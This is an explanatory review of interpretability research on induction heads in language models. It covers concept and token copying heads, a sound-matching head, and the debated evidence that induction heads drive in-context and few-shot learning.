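Their method relies on words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from a text where "waxwing" was about to be repeated and inserted it at the same position in a text where the word had not appeared before. If this made "ax" more likely once "w" was in place, the head was probably carrying the whole word, not just its first token. The head's concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and phrases. For the token copying score, they used random tokens and measured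 the increase for the very next token.

The top heads on the two scores hardly overlapped, and the scores were not correlated. When the model is about to repeat a word such as "windowpane", the token heads attend to the next token and the concept heads attend to the end of the word.

To see what each group does, the researchers disabled the top heads in Llama-2-7b and gave it lists of ten words to copy or transform. Without the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and give synonyms. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. It could copy English words in both cases. When they disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9b were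 less clear.

The concept heads appear to carry meaning independently of language. In one experiment, Feucht and colleagues recorded these heads' outputs while a model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted those outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child".

The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens, which suggested that the same heads copy and translate, but in these four models different heads mostly do each. High-scoring heads are therefore closer to plain copiers than Variengien suspected, but a test on random tokens will miss many of the heads that copy meaning. The division isn't perfect, since head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score and also attends to the ends of words.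 Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training.

### A head that matches by sound

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text, using a version of the prefix matching score measured on a standard dataset instead of random tokens. Heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. The score misses loose matching because it counts only identical tokens. One possible answer to Arora's question, then, is that a head can perform a form of induction that the score wasn't designed to detect.

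Their main example is the "fuzzy" poetry head, which copies literally after a loose match. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem. "Gleam" has not occurred before, so literal induction has nothing to match. The researchers broke the attention score down into the features that produce it and found that the head was matching the vowel sound at the end of the line. The same head also does standard induction on repeated words such as "I'm". Other heads match words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists.

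The poetry head fits Olah's picture well, because it applies one operation to sounds as well as tokens. But Luger and colleagues also found a head that does three unrelated things. Earlier research had found that it helps track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also links the parts of long words such as "interpretability" and of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

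On ordinary text, a head known for answering multiple-choice questions seems to pick out whatever content is relevant to what comes next, and multiple-choice answers are one case of this. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced because they can't yet describe that function precisely enough to test it.

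## What was claimed about in-context learning, and how it is misread

Variengien's second point concerns the way texts usually introduce induction heads. A text explains that they are a circuit of two attention heads, and then adds that they matter because they might account for most of the in-context learning in language models. It is natural to combine the two statements:

1. Induction heads are a circuit that researchers understand.
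2. Induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large models.
3. So researchers may already understand the circuit behind most in-context learning in large models.

The first two statements are defensible, but they use "induction heads" in different senses. The first refers to the two-head circuit in a toy model, and the second to heads in large models that pass a test on repeated random tokens. The conclusion follows only if the heads that pass the test also use that circuit, and the evidence for this comes from small models.

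A survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), makes this shift within a single paragraph. It introduces induction heads as heads that researchers assume are critical for in-context learning in large language models, then describes them as a circuit of two heads. However, it adds that the theory covers models with only two attention layers and leaves out MLPs. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is more careful. It describes the two-head circuit as the small model's mechanism and notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, though it maintains that the core principle stays the same.

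Chan and Variengien blame readers for the confusion, but the second Anthropic paper does connect the two meanings. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that large models contain circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" to the two-layer induction heads, and that these circuits are responsible for most in-context learning. This is close to the third statement above, but they call their evidence preliminary and indirect, so it is a mistake to treat the hypothesis as a finding.

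### The 50th token and the 500th

"In-context learning" has two meanings as well. It usually means few-shot learning, where a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to continue with a new case. Olsson and colleagues measured something broader, which is how much easier prediction gets as a text goes on:

in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

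They averaged this over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. The positions were somewhat arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results. By the 50th token a model can usually tell what language and what kind of document it is reading, so the score mostly leaves out that early gain. They preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular ability.

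The score also barely depends on model size. It is about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for models with at least two layers, including one with 13 billion parameters, once they are past an early stage of training. This means that a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as high a probability at position 500 as at position 50. The large model predicts better than a tiny one at every position, but it gains most of its lead in the first ten tokens. So if the large model is better at learning tasks from examples, this score won't show it.

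### Six arguments of unequal strength

The first argument is about timing. In the models with more than one layer, the score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Heads with high prefix matching scores appeared in the same window. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed neither change. On the opening paragraph of Harry Potter, the multi-layer models got better at predicting repeated sequences such as "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

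One would expect this if induction heads drove the improvement, but something else could have formed at the same time. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that other heads combining information across layers also form during the change. In large models, these other heads could together contribute more than the induction heads.

For the second argument they changed the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which gives even a one-layer model what it needs for induction:

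new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The head learns the number α in training, and σ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. That is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers intervened on what makes induction possible. But they tested only one- and two-layer models, and they warned that induction might not explain all in-context learning in larger ones.

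The third argument is the strongest. They disabled attention heads one at a time in the small models, which had up to six layers, and measured the score again. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Disabling most other heads raised the score, because the model became worse at ordinary prediction and so the context had more to improve. They did not run this experiment on the full-scale models because it would have taken a lot of compute.

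The remaining arguments mostly concern plausibility. Some heads that pass the random-token test also perform more abstract tasks, such as translation. The mechanism in small models could in principle work on abstract features as well as exact tokens. Since small and large models give similar results on all the measurements, the same explanation may hold for both.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence by type of model:

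| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models that readers care most about, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests on correlational evidence. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes the case as stronger for the moment when the heads form than for the end of training, because a model could later change how it learns from context while its in-context learning score stayed the same.

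### Shlegeris and Nanda on how people read the hypothesis

In July 2024 Nanda, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers, posted *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, an updated reading list for newcomers. Shlegeris commented that many people take the induction head hypothesis to be much stronger than the evidence supports. Nanda called this a fair point and added a caveat to the entry on the first paper, crediting "Buck". The caveat is that the paper somewhat overstates how fully we can understand tiny attention-only models.

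Nanda still recommended the paper. He thought the strict induction head is a good example of the kind of algorithm attention can implement, even if it isn't fully faithful to what happens in the model. Shlegeris, who differed mainly in emphasis, agreed that working through the idealised algorithm is healthy, as long as people know that it is only a small part of what those heads do. Newcomers won't know this unless someone tells them.

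The distinction is hard to maintain: Nanda's glossary separates "induction circuit" from "induction head", yet he wrote in his summary of the second paper that "a circuit was crucial to in-context learning". He called the finding that induction heads form at about the same time in all models "somewhat overblown", because his preliminary experiments suggested that the timing is sensitive to the learning rate and to how a model encodes position.

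### Few-shot learning relies mostly on other heads

As late as 2024, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* only that induction heads "may be critical" for in-context learning, and called it an interesting coincidence that the heads appear at the same time as the change in the loss. Researchers have since tested the link in larger models, but they usually identify induction heads by prefix matching alone, which is only half of the behavioural definition. A positive result would therefore show which heads matter, but not what circuit implements them.

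*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offered a rival explanation, in which certain heads carry a compact summary of the task in a prompt, such as "give the capital of this country". In GPT-J, some of the most important of these heads also attended like induction heads on repeated random tokens, but several others did not.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored induction heads by their attention on a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. To score function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, substituted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their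 outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

In the first test, disabling either induction heads or function vector heads reduced accuracy, though function vector heads mattered more. But heads' scores for the two kinds are correlated, so the researchers repeated the test, this time leaving on any heads in the top 2% for the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads still reduced it a lot.

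The difference between the 50th and 500th tokens gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this difference more than function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two measures capture very different things, and this explains much of the conflict with earlier research.

The second experiment shows only that induction heads contribute little to few-shot learning unless they also carry information about the task. It doesn't show that induction heads don't matter for few-shot learning, because it spared the heads that score highly on both tests, which are still induction heads under the behavioural definition.

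Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the test on three models of about 3 billion parameters and found the same split. The first was an ordinary transformer, the second started training with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers, and the third ran one block of layers twice. When they disabled larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot accuracy than the ordinary one, so how much induction heads matter depends partly on how a model gets its depth.

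### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads might still matter indirectly. In training checkpoints from seven models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had started with high induction scores, and none had changed in the other direction. They suggested that induction might be a stepping stone to function vector heads, and that removing induction heads during training could test this.

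Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment close to this. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its loss wherever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, because induction could give the right answer there. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. The model was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens than a model trained normally. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps.

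Few-shot learning developed anyway. The researchers tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers a model can't simply copy, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The new model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. With those examples excluded, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, which suggests the ordinary model got some of its answers by copying.

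This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't depend on the sudden formation of many strong induction heads. It doesn't show that a model can do without induction altogether, because some copying remained. A stricter version reduced random repetition by 89% and still beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the difference was significant, again with the answers excluded from the examples. But accuracy is low throughout, and the main results come from one training run per condition, checked with a larger model and two further runs.

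The experiment also suggests that the early jump in the in-context learning score reflects learning to copy. The ordinary model showed the jump, while the model that had little incentive to copy got worse on the score over training. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too, and the two models no longer differed significantly. Ordinary text repeats so much that learning to copy suddenly improves the loss. Olsson and colleagues were right about the timing, but it is little evidence about learning tasks from examples.

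In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training texts contribute most to induction heads in models with 14 to 160 million parameters. These texts were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. Removing them delayed the formation of induction heads, repeating them sped it up, and in-context learning shifted along with the heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the link between induction heads and in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by the fall in loss over a text, not by few-shot tasks, so their result is compatible with the one from the billion-parameter model, although the two appear to conflict. They accept that hidden confounders are possible, and repetitive text might also teach a model other ways of using context.

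### What copying does and doesn't explain

Induction heads do matter a great deal when a task consists of reproducing a sequence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a recall test on four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After recalling one item from a list, the instruction-tuned Llama model recalled the next item with a probability of 0.98. Disabling 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while disabling 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90.

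Even for copying, the highest-scoring heads are only part of the mechanism. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five induction heads identified by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of a model's gain from seeing random tokens a second time. Disabling a larger group of connected heads removed virtually all of the gain, although the other heads in the group had almost no effect individually. Tests that score one head at a time tend to miss such backups.

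Sometimes copying gives the wrong answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts that define made-up word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. A prompt might show that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um" and then ask for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying from the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Six models clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the right one, and three were in between.

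The researchers identified the heads that contributed most to the copied answer by measuring their effect on the output, not by using an induction score. In several models, disabling these heads made the copied answer less likely, but the preference for it remained. They also trained a small model with a penalty that stopped ten such heads from attending to the misleading ending, and the model still never produced the right form. In other training experiments, models learned to produce it from synthetic documents containing definitions of endings followed by requests for those endings.
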